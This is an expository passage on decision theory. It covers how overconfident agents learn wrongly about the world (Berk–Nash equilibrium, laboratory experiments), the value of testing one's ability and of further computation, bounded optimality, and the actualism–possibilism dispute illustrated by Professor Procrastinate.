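An agent that believes its ability is −1 is instead pleasantly surprised at first. It expects −1 from action 0 and gets 0, so it concludes that the state is better than it thought and raises its action. The higher action doesn't suit the true state, so output falls, which offsets part of the surprise and makes the agent less optimistic about the state. Its belief settles at about 0.56, where it expects an output of −1 + 0.56 = −0.44 and gets −0.8 × 0.56, which is the same up to rounding.

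A mistaken action always lowers output. An overconfident agent's output is already lower than it expected, so its mistakes widen the gap it has to explain. Mistakes narrow that gap for an underconfident agent, whose output is higher than it expected.

If each unit of mismatch causes a loss of k, and the agent's estimate of its ability is wrong by Δ, its long-run loss is kΔ/(1 − k) when it is overconfident and kΔ/(1 + k) when it is underconfident.

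| Cost per unit of mismatch | Overconfident by 1: belief | Loss | Underconfident by 1: belief | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The overconfident agent therefore ends up furthest from the right action when the choice of action matters most. Heidhues and colleagues prove this for a general class of output functions. For the loss-function version, they also prove that the long-run loss from underconfidence is always less than Δ, while the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of Δ.

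The limit on underconfidence applies only to where the agent ends up. If the underconfident agent in the example kept to action 0 until it knew its average output, it would infer that the state was 5, since a better state would also mean a larger mismatch. If it acted on that belief, it would lose 4, as much as the overconfident agent, before the next revision brought it back to 0.56. An agent that adjusted its action in small steps would avoid most of this temporary loss.

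### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The stable belief is a case of the more general *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced in 2016 for agents whose models of the world are misspecified, meaning that they exclude the truth. Robert Berk had shown in 1966 that a Bayesian who considers only false hypotheses comes to believe whichever of them is closest to the truth. When an agent chooses its own actions, its choices affect which hypothesis is closest, because different actions produce different data.

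For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is an action e and a belief that satisfy two conditions:

- The action is the best one given the belief.
- The belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that come closest to the true distribution of results when the agent takes action e.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a hypothesis θ it is

K(e, θ) = E[log(Q(y | e) / Q_θ(y | e))],

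where Q(y | e) is the true probability of the result y, Q_θ(y | e) is its probability under the hypothesis, and the average uses the true probabilities. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time but considers only two success rates possible, 0.4 and 0.7. The divergence is 0.02 for 0.4 and 0.09 for 0.7. After 50 successes in 100 attempts, the evidence favours 0.4 over 0.7 by about 800 to 1, so the agent becomes nearly certain of a false hypothesis. At the stable belief of −5 in the earlier example, the divergence is zero, because the agent's false account of the world predicts its results perfectly.

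Ghosh (2025), in *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning*, studies a version of the idea for Markov decision processes, where the best-fitting model is the one that predicts best in the situations the agent reaches most often. In one example, a worker believes that success at a task depends only on ability, when it also depends on how the previous attempt went. The worker's estimate of that ability then depends on unrelated factors, such as the cost of effort. Ghosh also derives an upper limit on how much an agent can lose in the long run by learning with a misspecified model.

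### When the errors cancel

Overconfidence doesn't always lead an agent to act badly. Heidhues and colleagues give a sufficient condition for self-defeating learning: a better state of the world calls for a higher action, but greater ability does not. Delegation meets this condition, because a manager should delegate more if her colleague is more able and less if she is more able herself. The condition also holds when the best policy depends on outside circumstances and hardly at all on the policymaker's skill.

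If the best action rises with both ability and the state, an overconfident agent starts with an action that is too high. Disappointing results lower its opinion of the state, so it lowers its action, which is at first an improvement. The process becomes self-defeating only if the best action depends much more on the state than on ability, so that the agent lowers its action well below the best one.

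The errors cancel when output depends on ability and the state only through some combination of them. Suppose a team's output is (a + φ)e − e²/2, where a is the agent's ability, φ is its teammate's ability (the state) and e is the agent's effort. The best effort is then a + φ. The agent's true ability is 2 and its teammate's is 3, but the agent thinks its own is 3. It learns from its results that the total is 5, so it wrongly concludes that its teammate's ability is 2, but it still chooses the right effort, 5. Heidhues and colleagues show that this is in effect the only kind of case in which long-run behaviour is right for every possible ability, error and state.

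The agent is protected here because the data can't separate its own ability from its teammate's, though statisticians usually count this as a defect. This also makes a partial correction risky. If someone convinced the agent that its own ability was 2 but left its opinion of its teammate unchanged, it would estimate the total at 4 and work too little until new results corrected the estimate.

### Entering too easily and quitting too early

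Now suppose the agent can leave the task for an outside option, and that every output in the loss-function example is 10 higher. The task is then worth 10 to an agent that takes the right action. The overconfident agent initially thinks it is worth 11, so it will turn down an outside option worth 10.5, which it should accept. This is the familiar harm of overconfidence, and Heidhues and colleagues cite evidence of it among company founders and chief executives.

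The task is worth 10, so if the outside option is worth 8, the agent should never leave. But as the agent lowers its estimate of the state, it also lowers its estimate of the task's value, which drops below 8 once it believes the state is worse than −3. In the earlier table, this happens at the eighth revision. The agent then gives up the task for the less valuable outside option because it overestimated its own ability.

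The agent gains by leaving, because at a belief of −3 its action produces only 7.6, though it would gain more by returning to action 0. Heidhues and colleagues expect such an agent to move from one task that depends on ability to another, blaming each in turn, and eventually settle for a task in which ability matters less. They had found no direct evidence for this prediction, but they note that many documented effects of executives' overconfidence, such as mergers, involve new ventures rather than persistence in old ones.

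### Why the results never reveal the mistake

An agent holding the stable belief could check its model by subtracting its predictions from its results, but the differences would look just like the random noise it expects. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this holds even for an infinite record, and for any subset of periods the agent picks in advance.

The agent would discover its error if it changed its action. Its stable belief is that the state is −5, so it expects that moving its action from −5 to −4 would create a mismatch of 1 and lower its output from −4 to −4.8. In fact its output would rise to −3.2. No single state could explain both results if the agent's ability were 1, since the output from action −5 would imply a state of −5 and the output from action −4 would imply a state of about −4.1. But the agent is confident that trying −4 would lower its output by 0.8, so it won't try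 it without some reason to test its belief deliberately.

### Experiments

Heidhues and colleagues support their account partly with descriptions of workplaces. In what Manzoni and Barsoux call the "set-up-to-fail syndrome", a manager responds to a disappointing subordinate with closer control and duller tasks, and the subordinate loses motivation. Cases like this fit the model, but they don't show whether the manager was overconfident or the subordinate was weak. In a laboratory, by contrast, researchers know the true state and can measure ability.

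In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* (Götte and Kozakiewicz, 2020), 171 people took a ten-minute intelligence test and were ranked but not told their results. A week later, they estimated their rank and then guessed hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses for each number. Their feedback was higher if their rank was higher, if the hidden number was higher and if their guess was closer to it. They had tables showing which combinations of rank and number fitted any given feedback. Someone who overestimated his rank, and so looked at the wrong row, would read off a number that was too low.

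Each participant played six rounds. In three, the feedback always reflected the latest guess. In the other three, it reflected only the first guess, so later guesses could not affect what the participant learned. The researchers classed 79 people as overconfident, 79 as underconfident and 13 as accurate.

For the overconfident participants, the average gap between the hidden number and the guess was larger when feedback followed their guesses, by 1.12 on the third guess and 1.21 on the fourth. The gap did not differ significantly on the second guess, when they had the same information in both kinds of round. For the underconfident participants, the gap was smaller when feedback followed their guesses, by 1.35 on the third guess and 1.31 on the fourth. These results match the asymmetry in the theory.

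The effect on overconfident participants was much smaller than the theory implies. On average, they overestimated their rank by 29 percentage points. With the experiment's payoff formula and a hidden number of 0, someone with that bias should guess about −5.7 on the third attempt if the feedback reflects only the first guess, and about −9.4 if it reflects the latest one. The lower limit of −10 would reduce this gap of 3.7 for people with larger biases. The overconfident participants also learned something about themselves, which the model rules out. By the end, their average bias had fallen to 17 points, although 61 of the 79 were still overconfident.

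Pride seems to explain part of the remaining error. In another version with 151 people, the feedback depended on a stranger's rank, which the participant had also estimated. On the fourth guess, those who had overestimated the stranger missed the number by 4.1 on average, compared with 5.3 for those who had overestimated themselves. Another test of the theory, by Marray, Krishna and Tang, found a small effect for overconfident people and none for underconfident ones.

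Someone can reason well and still make an estimate of their own ability that turns out too high. Heidhues and colleagues mention an argument by Benoît and Dubra that much of the classic evidence for overconfidence is consistent with correct priors and Bayesian updating. Suppose half of all agents are strong and always pass a certain test, while the weak half pass it 60% of the time. Then 80% of agents pass, and each agent who passes should assign a 62.5% chance to being strong. Most agents will rationally believe that they are probably in the better half, and their estimates will be calibrated. But the theory of misguided learning assumes that an agent is certain of something false, which can't happen to an agent with a correct prior.

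Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, tested for certainty directly. Participants took a short reasoning test and assigned a probability to their score falling in each fifth of the ranking. Özyılmaz reports that 34% gave no probability to their true fifth or any lower one. (The regression tables cover 42 such people out of 128, or 33%.) Each participant then managed an investment project of unknown quality for 1,000 periods. Profit depended on ability, but the best investment was equal to the project's quality, on a scale from 0 to 100. To rule out errors of calculation, an on-screen report showed the quality implied by the results so far for each possible level of ability.

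The overconfident group at first invested slightly more than the best amount, but the difference was not significant. Over the last 500 periods, they invested about 10 points too little, while the other participants stayed close to the best amount. This supports the claim that overconfidence makes people too pessimistic about the world.

The experiment did not confirm that acting on this pessimism makes it worse. Some participants saw results from their own investments, and the rest saw results from a fixed investment of 100. In the last block of periods, overconfident participants in both groups were about equally far from the best choice. This is weak evidence against such a feedback loop, because the effect should be small with this profit formula. Someone with an ability score of 40 who is certain it is 60, and whose project has a quality of 50, should end up investing 43.75 if his results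 come from the fixed investment and 40 if they come from his own. The estimated difference between the groups had a standard error of 4.7 points, so a difference of this size could easily have gone unnoticed.

Another explanation, Özyılmaz suggests, is that people revised their opinions of themselves. By the end, 22% of the overconfident group gave some probability to their true level. These people either had been less certain than they said or had replaced their model with a different one.

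### Agents that can change their minds about themselves

Hestermann and Le Yaouanq study an agent that is uncertain about both its ability and the state of the world. According to Götte and Kozakiewicz, the study covers states that stay fixed, change by themselves or change with the agent's actions.

Suppose average output is ability plus the state, and both are truly 0. The agent initially expects its ability to be 1 and the state to be 0, with equal (normally distributed) uncertainty about each. From a long record in one place, it can learn only that the sum is 0. It therefore lowers both estimates by 0.5, putting its ability at 0.5 and the state at −0.5, and more experience there will not improve them. If it works in n places whose states vary independently around 0, its estimate of its ability falls on average to 1/(n + 1), or 0.1 after nine places, because the effects of the states average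 out while its ability is the same everywhere.

An agent that chooses when to move gets the evidence it needs to correct its view of itself only if it moves. An overconfident agent is disappointed by its results and partly blames its surroundings, which gives it a reason to leave. An underconfident agent is pleasantly surprised, partly credits its surroundings, and may stay. Underconfidence could therefore last longer than overconfidence in such agents. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that moving has the opposite effect, because a new task lets the overconfident agent keep blaming circumstances and so slows its learning about itself. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the agent compares its results across tasks or explains each result separately.

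Biased evidence can also keep an agent overconfident. Heidhues and colleagues consider an agent that is uncertain of its ability and observes total output and a measure of its own contribution relative to everything else. Adding the two measures cancels everything but ability, so half their sum is a good estimate of it. But if the agent overestimates its relative contribution by 2 units, its estimate of its ability will end up 1 unit too high, and its belief about the state will go wrong exactly as before. Such bias is common among people. When Ross and Sicoly asked married couples what share of various chores each of them did, each couple's answers typically added up to more than 100%.

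### Why overconfidence can survive a comparison of models

An agent might also suspect that its whole model is wrong and compare it with a rival. Ba (2021), in *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent that uses one model at a time and switches to the rival once the observed results are sufficiently more likely under it. A model is *globally robust* if, for some starting beliefs, the agent has a chance of keeping it forever against any rival, including the true model.

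Ba applies this to a version of the teamwork problem with a limited number of possible actions and finds that every degree of overconfidence is globally robust. Mild underconfidence is also globally robust. As underconfidence increases, it is robust in some ranges, but in the ranges between them a more accurate self-image would displace it.

Overconfidence survives because it tends to lead the agent to a single action, and the results of one action aren't enough to distinguish the effect of ability from that of the state. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the underconfident agent, which thinks its ability is −1, can choose only action 0 or action 2. Taking action 0 leads it to believe that the state is 5, so it switches to action 2. Taking action 2 leads it to believe that the state is 0.56, so it switches back. It keeps alternating, and because no single state explains both sets of results,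 a rival model with the correct ability fits better. Now suppose the overconfident agent can choose only action 0 or action −2. Taking action 0 leads it to believe that the state is −0.56, for which 0 is still the better action. It therefore keeps taking action 0, and its wrong model fits everything it sees.

This could help explain why overconfidence is more common than underconfidence even if nobody enjoys thinking well of themselves. However, global robustness means only that a model can last. Ba also shows that the agent's starting beliefs must be concentrated near the final ones, or some rival will displace the model. A later version, Ba's *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple wrong model with entrenched beliefs can be more robust than a complicated model that includes the truth.

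A model that fits the data better doesn't always lead to better decisions. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which Misperceptions Persist?*, assume that models spread through a population when they lead to higher payoffs. A wrong model can then survive because people who switch to a better-fitting one, which may still be wrong, take actions with lower payoffs.

Separate evidence about ability makes overconfidence harder to maintain. In one of Ba's examples, a worker with an ability of 1 believes it is 2, and his teammate's ability is 3. His supervisor gives him regular reviews that depend only on his own ability. He expects them to average 4, but they average 1, so his model is no longer globally robust. But suppose he considers only models in which he is at least as able as his teammate. He comes to believe that they both have an ability of 2, and so expects an average output of 8 when the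 true average is 9. A lower opinion of himself would fit the reviews better, but he would then have to lower his opinion of his teammate too, which would fit the output worse. His existing model can therefore persist among the nearby models he is willing to consider, even though both of its predictions are wrong.

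## Paying to find out: testing an ability and thinking longer

In Ba's example, the supervisor's reviews gave the worker separate evidence about his ability without using any of his time or resources. An agent usually has to give something up to get such evidence, such as the time a trial run takes. Thinking longer can also improve a choice, but it takes time too. Decision theory values testing and further thought in the same way, by how much the agent expects them to improve its final choice, minus the value of the time or other resources they use.

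### What a test of ability is worth

Suppose a strategy has a utility of 10 if the agent can carry it out and −10 if it can't, while declining has a utility of 0. The agent thinks it has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the strategy, so attempting it also has an expected utility of 0. Before choosing, the agent can take a test that is right 80% of the time and lowers its utility by 1.

The test result is positive half the time. The agent's credence in its ability then rises to 0.8, and attempting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. If the result is negative, its credence falls to 0.2 and attempting would be worth −6, so it declines. Taking the test is therefore worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 2, compared with 0 for choosing without the test.

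For a test with possible results t and a cost k, the gain is

Σ_t P(t) · max_s V(s | t) − max_s V(s) − k,

where V(s | t) is the value of the strategy s after the result t. A test that always revealed the truth would be worth 5 before its cost in this example, so the agent should never pay more than 5 for any test.

The gain comes entirely from results that change the choice, so it depends on what the agent believes beforehand.

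| Credence in ability | Value without the test | Value with the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The test is worth taking only if the agent's credence is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below 0.2 or above 0.8, neither result would change the agent's choice, so the test would have no value even if it were free. At a credence of 0.5, a test that costs 1 is worth taking only if it is right more than 60% of the time.

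An overconfident agent can therefore turn down the evidence it most needs. Suppose its credence is 0.9 but only half of such agents are able. Following the test's result would raise its true expected payoff from 0 to 2, yet the agent estimates that buying the test would lower its expected payoff by 1. Even if the test were free, a negative result would lower its credence only to 0.69, and it would still make the attempt.

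The outside option can also affect which strategy the agent should test first. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two uncertain strategies. Strategy A is worth 1.5 or −1.5, and strategy B is worth 1.75 or 0.25, with even odds for each. Learning the true value of either strategy subtracts 0.2 from the agent's utility. If the outside option is worth 0, testing A first gives an expected value of 1.05 and testing B first gives 1.01. If the outside option is worth 1, testing A first gives 1.14 and testing B first gives 1.20. The agent therefore can't rank its possible tests without considering the outside option.

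### Certainty and the value of exploring

An agent that is certain of its ability will not give up any payoff to test it, because no result can change a credence of 1. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story about colonial India. The governor offered a bounty for dead cobras, and local people began breeding cobras to collect it. Many escaped, so the bounty increased the number of snakes. In the formal version, the governor is certain that a bounty will reduce the number, so he sees no value in exploring. He compares only the immediate payoffs, which he expects to be −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. The actual payoff with the bounty is −5.

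The governor discovers his mistake because the action he prefers happens to reveal it. Halpern and colleagues contrast him with an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe never skips a prayer, so it never sees evidence against its belief.

An agent that is unsure of its ability and will face the same choice again can use an attempt as the test. Halpern and colleagues value an action by its immediate utility plus the discounted value of choosing again with updated beliefs. When the agent's credence in its ability is 0.4, a single attempt at the strategy that yields 10 if the agent is able and −10 if it isn't has an expected utility of −2. But if the attempt reveals whether the agent is able, and the agent can repeat it once with the utility discounted by a factor of 0.9, the first attempt is worth −2 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.6.

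Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that suspects its model is incomplete without knowing what is missing. It estimates the chance ξ that an action will produce a result it can't explain, and the value v* of making such a discovery. The action is then worth

ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (its value if nothing inexplicable happens).

Suppose an unfamiliar action has a 10% chance (ξ) of producing a surprise valued at 30 (v*), and is otherwise worth 4. Its expected value is 6.6, so the agent would choose it over a familiar action worth 6 but not over one worth 7. The agent therefore has a reason to test an ability even when its current model leaves no uncertainty about that ability. However, it has to guess both ξ and v*, since they concern possibilities outside its model.

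### The value of computation

Thinking can change a choice without supplying new evidence about the world. Savage's ideal reasoner would already know everything that follows from its beliefs, so it would gain nothing from thinking. A real agent doesn't know what its calculations will show, so it needs to assign probabilities to their results.

Hay and colleagues trace the idea of choosing computations by their expected benefit to work by Matheson and I. J. Good in 1968. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, applied it to programs that play board games, treating each step of the search for a move as a decision. This kind of reasoning about how to reason is called *metareasoning*. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final choice if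 the agent performs it and then continues in the best way, minus a penalty for all that thinking. The agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts.

The definition requires the agent to consider every later computation. Russell and Wefald simplified it by assuming that each computation would be the last. The value of a computation c with the agent's present beliefs b is then

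E[max_s V(s | b′)] − max_s V(s | b) − cost(c),

where b′ stands for its beliefs afterwards. This is the formula for the value of a test, with the result of a computation in place of the result of a test.

The single-step assumption can make an agent stop too early. Suppose the agent's credence in its ability to carry out the earlier strategy, which yields a utility of 10 or −10, is 0.15. It can run mental rehearsals that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each rehearsal uses up 0.2 of utility. One positive rehearsal would raise its credence only to 0.41, so it would still decline, and the single-step formula gives the rehearsal a value of −0.2. But two positive rehearsals would raise its credence to 0.74, which is enough to justify an attempt. If the agent runs the second rehearsal only after a positive first one, the plan's expected utility is 0.62 before subtracting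 the utility used by rehearsals and about 0.36 after.

Hay and colleagues prove that the error goes only one way: whenever the single-step rule recommends more thinking, so does the best policy. They also set limits on how much thinking can be worthwhile. Suppose success pays 1, failure pays 0, and the outside option is worth λ. The agent initially considers every chance of success equally likely, and it can simulate an attempt at a cost of c. The best policy then runs at most

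λ(1 − λ)/c − 3

simulations, which is 22 if λ is 0.5 and c is 0.01. The limit exists because each simulation shifts the agent's estimate by less than the one before.

The best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility used by each computation. If each rehearsal uses 0.2 and the prior is even, this limit is 5/0.2 = 25. In a particular case, though, the number may have no limit. Suppose the agent knows that a strategy succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the outside option is worth 0.5. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure returns the agent to even odds. It then faces the same decision as at the start, since it can't recover the utility it has already spent. Continuing may therefore be right, and the agent can end up spending more on the decision than the decision was worth.

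An agent should also be more willing to simulate a strategy that looks poor than to try it for real. A real attempt at a bad strategy produces a bad result, but simulating one usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues criticise a widely used game-playing search method for ignoring this difference, because its rule for choosing simulations comes from problems in which every trial has real consequences.

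### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the value of a computation is also a computation. If working out whether a rehearsal is worthwhile uses 0.3 units of utility, and the rehearsal itself uses 0.2, the agent would do better just to run the rehearsal. But the agent may not know this without more thinking, which would also use utility, and this threatens an infinite regress. According to *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, identifying the best computations is so demanding that one of the founders of metareasoning eventually abandoned the approach.

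In practice, designers stop the regress with a rule that takes little computation and that the agent applies without further thought. The single-step rule is the simplest. Russell and Wefald showed that its assumption does not hold in general, but their Othello program still soundly beat a standard search program with the same method of evaluating positions, while examining significantly fewer positions. Hay and colleagues proposed a *blinkered* rule, under which the agent looks more than one computation ahead but considers only computations about a single action at a time. This avoids some premature stopping, though Callaway and colleagues note that the rule is harder to use on large problems and doesn't apply directly to planning.

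Another solution is to do the metareasoning beforehand. Callaway and colleagues observe that, if more thinking never makes the expected choice worse, the benefit of a computation lies between the benefit of stopping right after it and the benefit of knowing everything. Their method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted average of quantities like these, minus a multiple of the penalty for performing it, and learns the weights from practice.

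They tested this on a problem much like the contract. The program predicted which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which lowered its score. For every size of deduction they tried, the program scored at most 5.2% less than the best possible policy. Where the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the program scored 20.3% more on average than the single-step rule. But finding the weights took 500 rounds of 2,500 practice problems each, so the method makes sense only for an agent that will face many similar decisions.

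### Bounded optimality

If someone can settle the rule for thinking in advance, they can ask which rule would be best for a given machine. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian define rationality as having that best rule. They first reject three other standards. A perfectly rational agent would need to calculate instantly. A program that always finds the right chess move eventually may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. An agent that chose the ideal sequence of computations for each decision would often find that choice harder than the decision itself.

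Let M be a machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and **E** a set of environments with a probability for each. If V(l, M, **E**) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program l, the *bounded-optimal* program is

l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, **E**).

Time spent thinking needs no separate term, because V already reflects anything that goes wrong while the program is running. For example, a chess program that finds a brilliant move after its time has run out loses the game. The standard is always achievable in principle, because the maximum is over programs that the machine can run.

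This formula resembles the selection rule, with programs as the strategies, but a designer may do the maximising. Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as part of the designer's problem, and the finished program need not represent it. The program doesn't need a self-model either. If estimating its own chances of success would take more time than the estimates are worth, the best program will act without them. The designer can also end the regress by doing the metareasoning before the program starts.

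Suppose, for example, that a program has two methods. The quick one takes 1 second and gives an answer worth 0.5, and the slow one takes 6 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.9. The program must act when a signal arrives, which is equally likely to happen at any moment in the next 10 seconds. If it has no answer by then, it gets nothing.

| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| quick method only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
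| slow method only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| quick method, then slow | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57 |

The best program runs both methods in order without checking whether to continue. Russell and Subramanian give procedures for finding the best sequence from any list of methods. In a simulation of a machine that reads postcodes on letters, they chose from 40 neural networks of different speeds. At the most favourable rate of letter arrival, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. It also handled irregular arrivals better.

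The designer still has to know how good each method is. Russell and Subramanian show that if the designer learns the methods and their quality from experience, the resulting program probably falls short of the best one by no more than ε + 2ε_q, where ε is the largest shortfall in the quality of the learned methods and ε_q is the largest error in the estimates of that quality. If ε is 0.02 and ε_q is 0.03, the program probably falls short by at most 0.08.

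They also acknowledge that strict bounded optimality may be too demanding for more complex agents, so they propose a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would match any rival running on the original machine. One such program runs methods suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. In their example, on a machine four times as fast, it can match a program designed for the actual distribution of deadlines, so the designer doesn't need to know that distribution in advance.

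### How people learn which method to use

People can learn from experience which methods of thinking to use, without a designer to choose for them. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy selection as rational metareasoning*, argue that people gradually learn to make more rational use of heuristics, which are simple methods that sometimes fail. In their model, people learn to predict how well each method will perform on a given problem and choose the one with the best balance between benefit and time spent.

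Sorting a list shows the advantage of predicting performance from the features of a problem. If swapping neighbouring items takes 2 seconds plus 1 second for every item out of place, and splitting the list and merging the parts always takes 10 seconds, then swapping is faster when fewer than 8 items are out of place. Someone who has learned these rules will choose the faster method even for lists unlike any they have seen, while someone who remembers only each method's average time will use the same method every time.

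Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, used their theory to choose between computer sorting algorithms, and it outperformed existing selection methods. In an experiment, participants quickly learned to adapt their method to the problem. Their choices fitted the theory but not earlier accounts of how people choose. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), Lieder and Griffiths's model also captured how people apply what they have learned to new problems.

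Other evidence suggests that people match their methods to the task. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* describes how people tend to consider only a few features of their options when those are enough to identify the best one. But people don't always choose by performance. In an experiment reported in *Perseveration on cognitive strategies*, participants practised mental and manual rotation and then chose between them. Seven people used mental rotation in more than 90% of trials, and another seven used manual rotation as often. About two thirds of these people gave performance as their reason, yet their performance had not differed especially much between the two methods. The clearest difference was that those who preferred mental rotation had been about 0.3 seconds faster with it by the end of practice.

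Learning to plan in this way is harder than learning to choose between complete methods, because the value of imagining one future step depends on which steps the agent will imagine next. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning?* (2023) suggests that people may learn an approximate solution by trial and error. Earlier studies used this idea to explain how people learn how many steps to plan ahead.

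### Limiting information instead of pricing computation

The information-theoretic approach of Ortega and colleagues limits how much an agent's choice can depend on its utilities, instead of deducting utility for each computation. The agent draws candidate policies at random from a distribution that reflects its prior knowledge. It accepts a candidate of utility U with probability e^{α(U − U*)}, where U* is the highest utility possible and α sets how selective the agent is. With α = 5 and U* = 1, it accepts a policy worth 0.9 about 61% of the time and one worth 0.5 about 8% of the time. In a simulation with a million policies, the number the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to α, with diminishing gains in utility. The total number of policies makes no difference if good ones remain equally common. The agent avoids the regress because it never has to calculate whether another inspection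 is worthwhile. Someone still has to choose α, however. We can judge that choice by bounded optimality, comparing the results of different values on the actual machine.

### When finding out does harm

The value of a test depends on the agent keeping its outside option afterwards. If the test in the first example were a trial run that reduced the value of declining from 0 to −5, a negative result would leave the agent with −5. Taking the test would then be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) − 1 = −0.5, so the agent would do better not to start. A trial can also do damage directly. In the formal version of the cobra story, removing the bounty returns the snake population to its old level, but real escaped snakes could keep breeding.

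A test may also measure something easier than the real task. Suppose able agents still pass 80% of the time, but unable agents pass 60% of the time, not 20% as the agent assumes. The agent expects the test to raise its payoff from 0 to 2. But a pass should raise its credence that it is able only to 0.57, and attempting the task after every pass earns just enough on average to cover the cost of the test. If unable agents passed as often as able ones, the agent would lose 1 on average. More practice runs of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because they would measure only how well the agent does in practice.

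An agent can also misjudge how fast it thinks. The plan of up to two rehearsals was worth 0.36 when each rehearsal lowered utility by 0.2. If each takes three times as long as the agent expects, and so lowers utility by 0.6, the plan is worth about −0.15. With a fixed deadline the loss can be larger. Suppose a program has 8 seconds and relies on a slow method that is estimated to take 6 seconds and give an answer worth 0.9. If the method takes 9 seconds, the program gets nothing. Running the quick method first would guarantee an answer worth 0.5 and still leave enough time for the slow method if the estimate was right. Russell and Subramanian assume in their main results that the designer knows how long each method takes, and they left learning these times for later work.

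## Predicting one's own later choices and the effects of confidence

An agent that plans to run a quick method before a slow one, or to stop rehearsing after a bad result, relies on its own later choices as well as its skill. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who can't rely on his later choices. He has been invited to write a review and is able to write it, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review, the second best is that he declines, and the worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it.

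Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and −10, and let q now be his credence that he would write the review if he accepted. The payoffs are ten times those in the earlier contract, so accepting is worth 20q − 10, and he should accept only if q is above 1/2. Even a fairly disciplined person's chance of finishing can fall below 1/2 when a task requires the same choice many times. If the review takes ten evenings, and each evening he has an independent 95% chance of choosing to work, he finishes with probability 0.60 and accepting is worth about 2. At 93% per evening, the probability is 0.48 and he should decline.

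The professor may also be able to change q. Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, mentions a writer who knows that he won't finish a paper without a deadline. Suppose the professor's q is 0.3, and a strict deadline would raise it to 0.8 but reduce his utility by 1 through stress. Accepting is worth −4 without the deadline and 5 with it.

### Actualism and possibilism

*Actualists* think the professor ought to decline, because we should judge an option by what the agent would do if he took it. *Possibilists* think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, the two groups disagree about whether an agent's obligations depend at all on how he would freely act.

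The selection rule agrees with actualism, except that it uses the agent's credence about his later conduct instead of the facts about it. Possibilism in effect sets q to 1, just as the classical rule assumed that Jane would get across the creek if she tried to ford it. If q is really 0.1, accepting is worth −8. A possibilist can answer that we should advise the professor to decline, but that he is still obliged to accept and write, since only his laziness prevents it. That may be a fair judgment of him, but it doesn't help him decide how to reply to the invitation.

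Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by having bad habits. A diligent colleague who received the same invitation would have to accept it, but the professor may decline because he is lazy. The objection is more serious when other people suffer. If a man would otherwise break both of a stranger's arms, actualism implies that he ought to break just one.

White (2020) argues in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* that predictions about our own free conduct can be relevant to what we ought to do. Because we are imperfect, we have a responsibility to manage ourselves, which seems to require considering how we are likely to go wrong. He denies that doing so always evades responsibility for our conduct, but he thinks there are limits on how we may use such predictions.

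Actualists can also say that the violent man ought to break neither arm, because he could do that and it would be better still. But by the same reasoning, the professor ought to decline and also ought to accept and then write, and he can't do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a blog post, quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply. The professor ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, that reason would no longer hold, and he would have done everything he ought to do.

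*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) separates how to evaluate options from which options to compare. According to the paper, the right set of options depends on what we want to know. Declining is better if we compare it only with accepting, but if we divide accepting into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write", "accept and write" is best.

### Chisholm's paradox

Roderick Chisholm described a conflict of this kind in 1963. Applied to the professor, it consists of four statements that all sound true:

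1. He ought to write the review.
2. It ought to be that if he writes the review, he accepts the invitation.
3. If he believes he won't write, he ought not to accept.
4. He believes he won't write.

Under the standard logic of obligation, the first two statements imply that he ought to accept, and the last two imply that he ought not to. Chisholm concluded that the standard logic was wrong.

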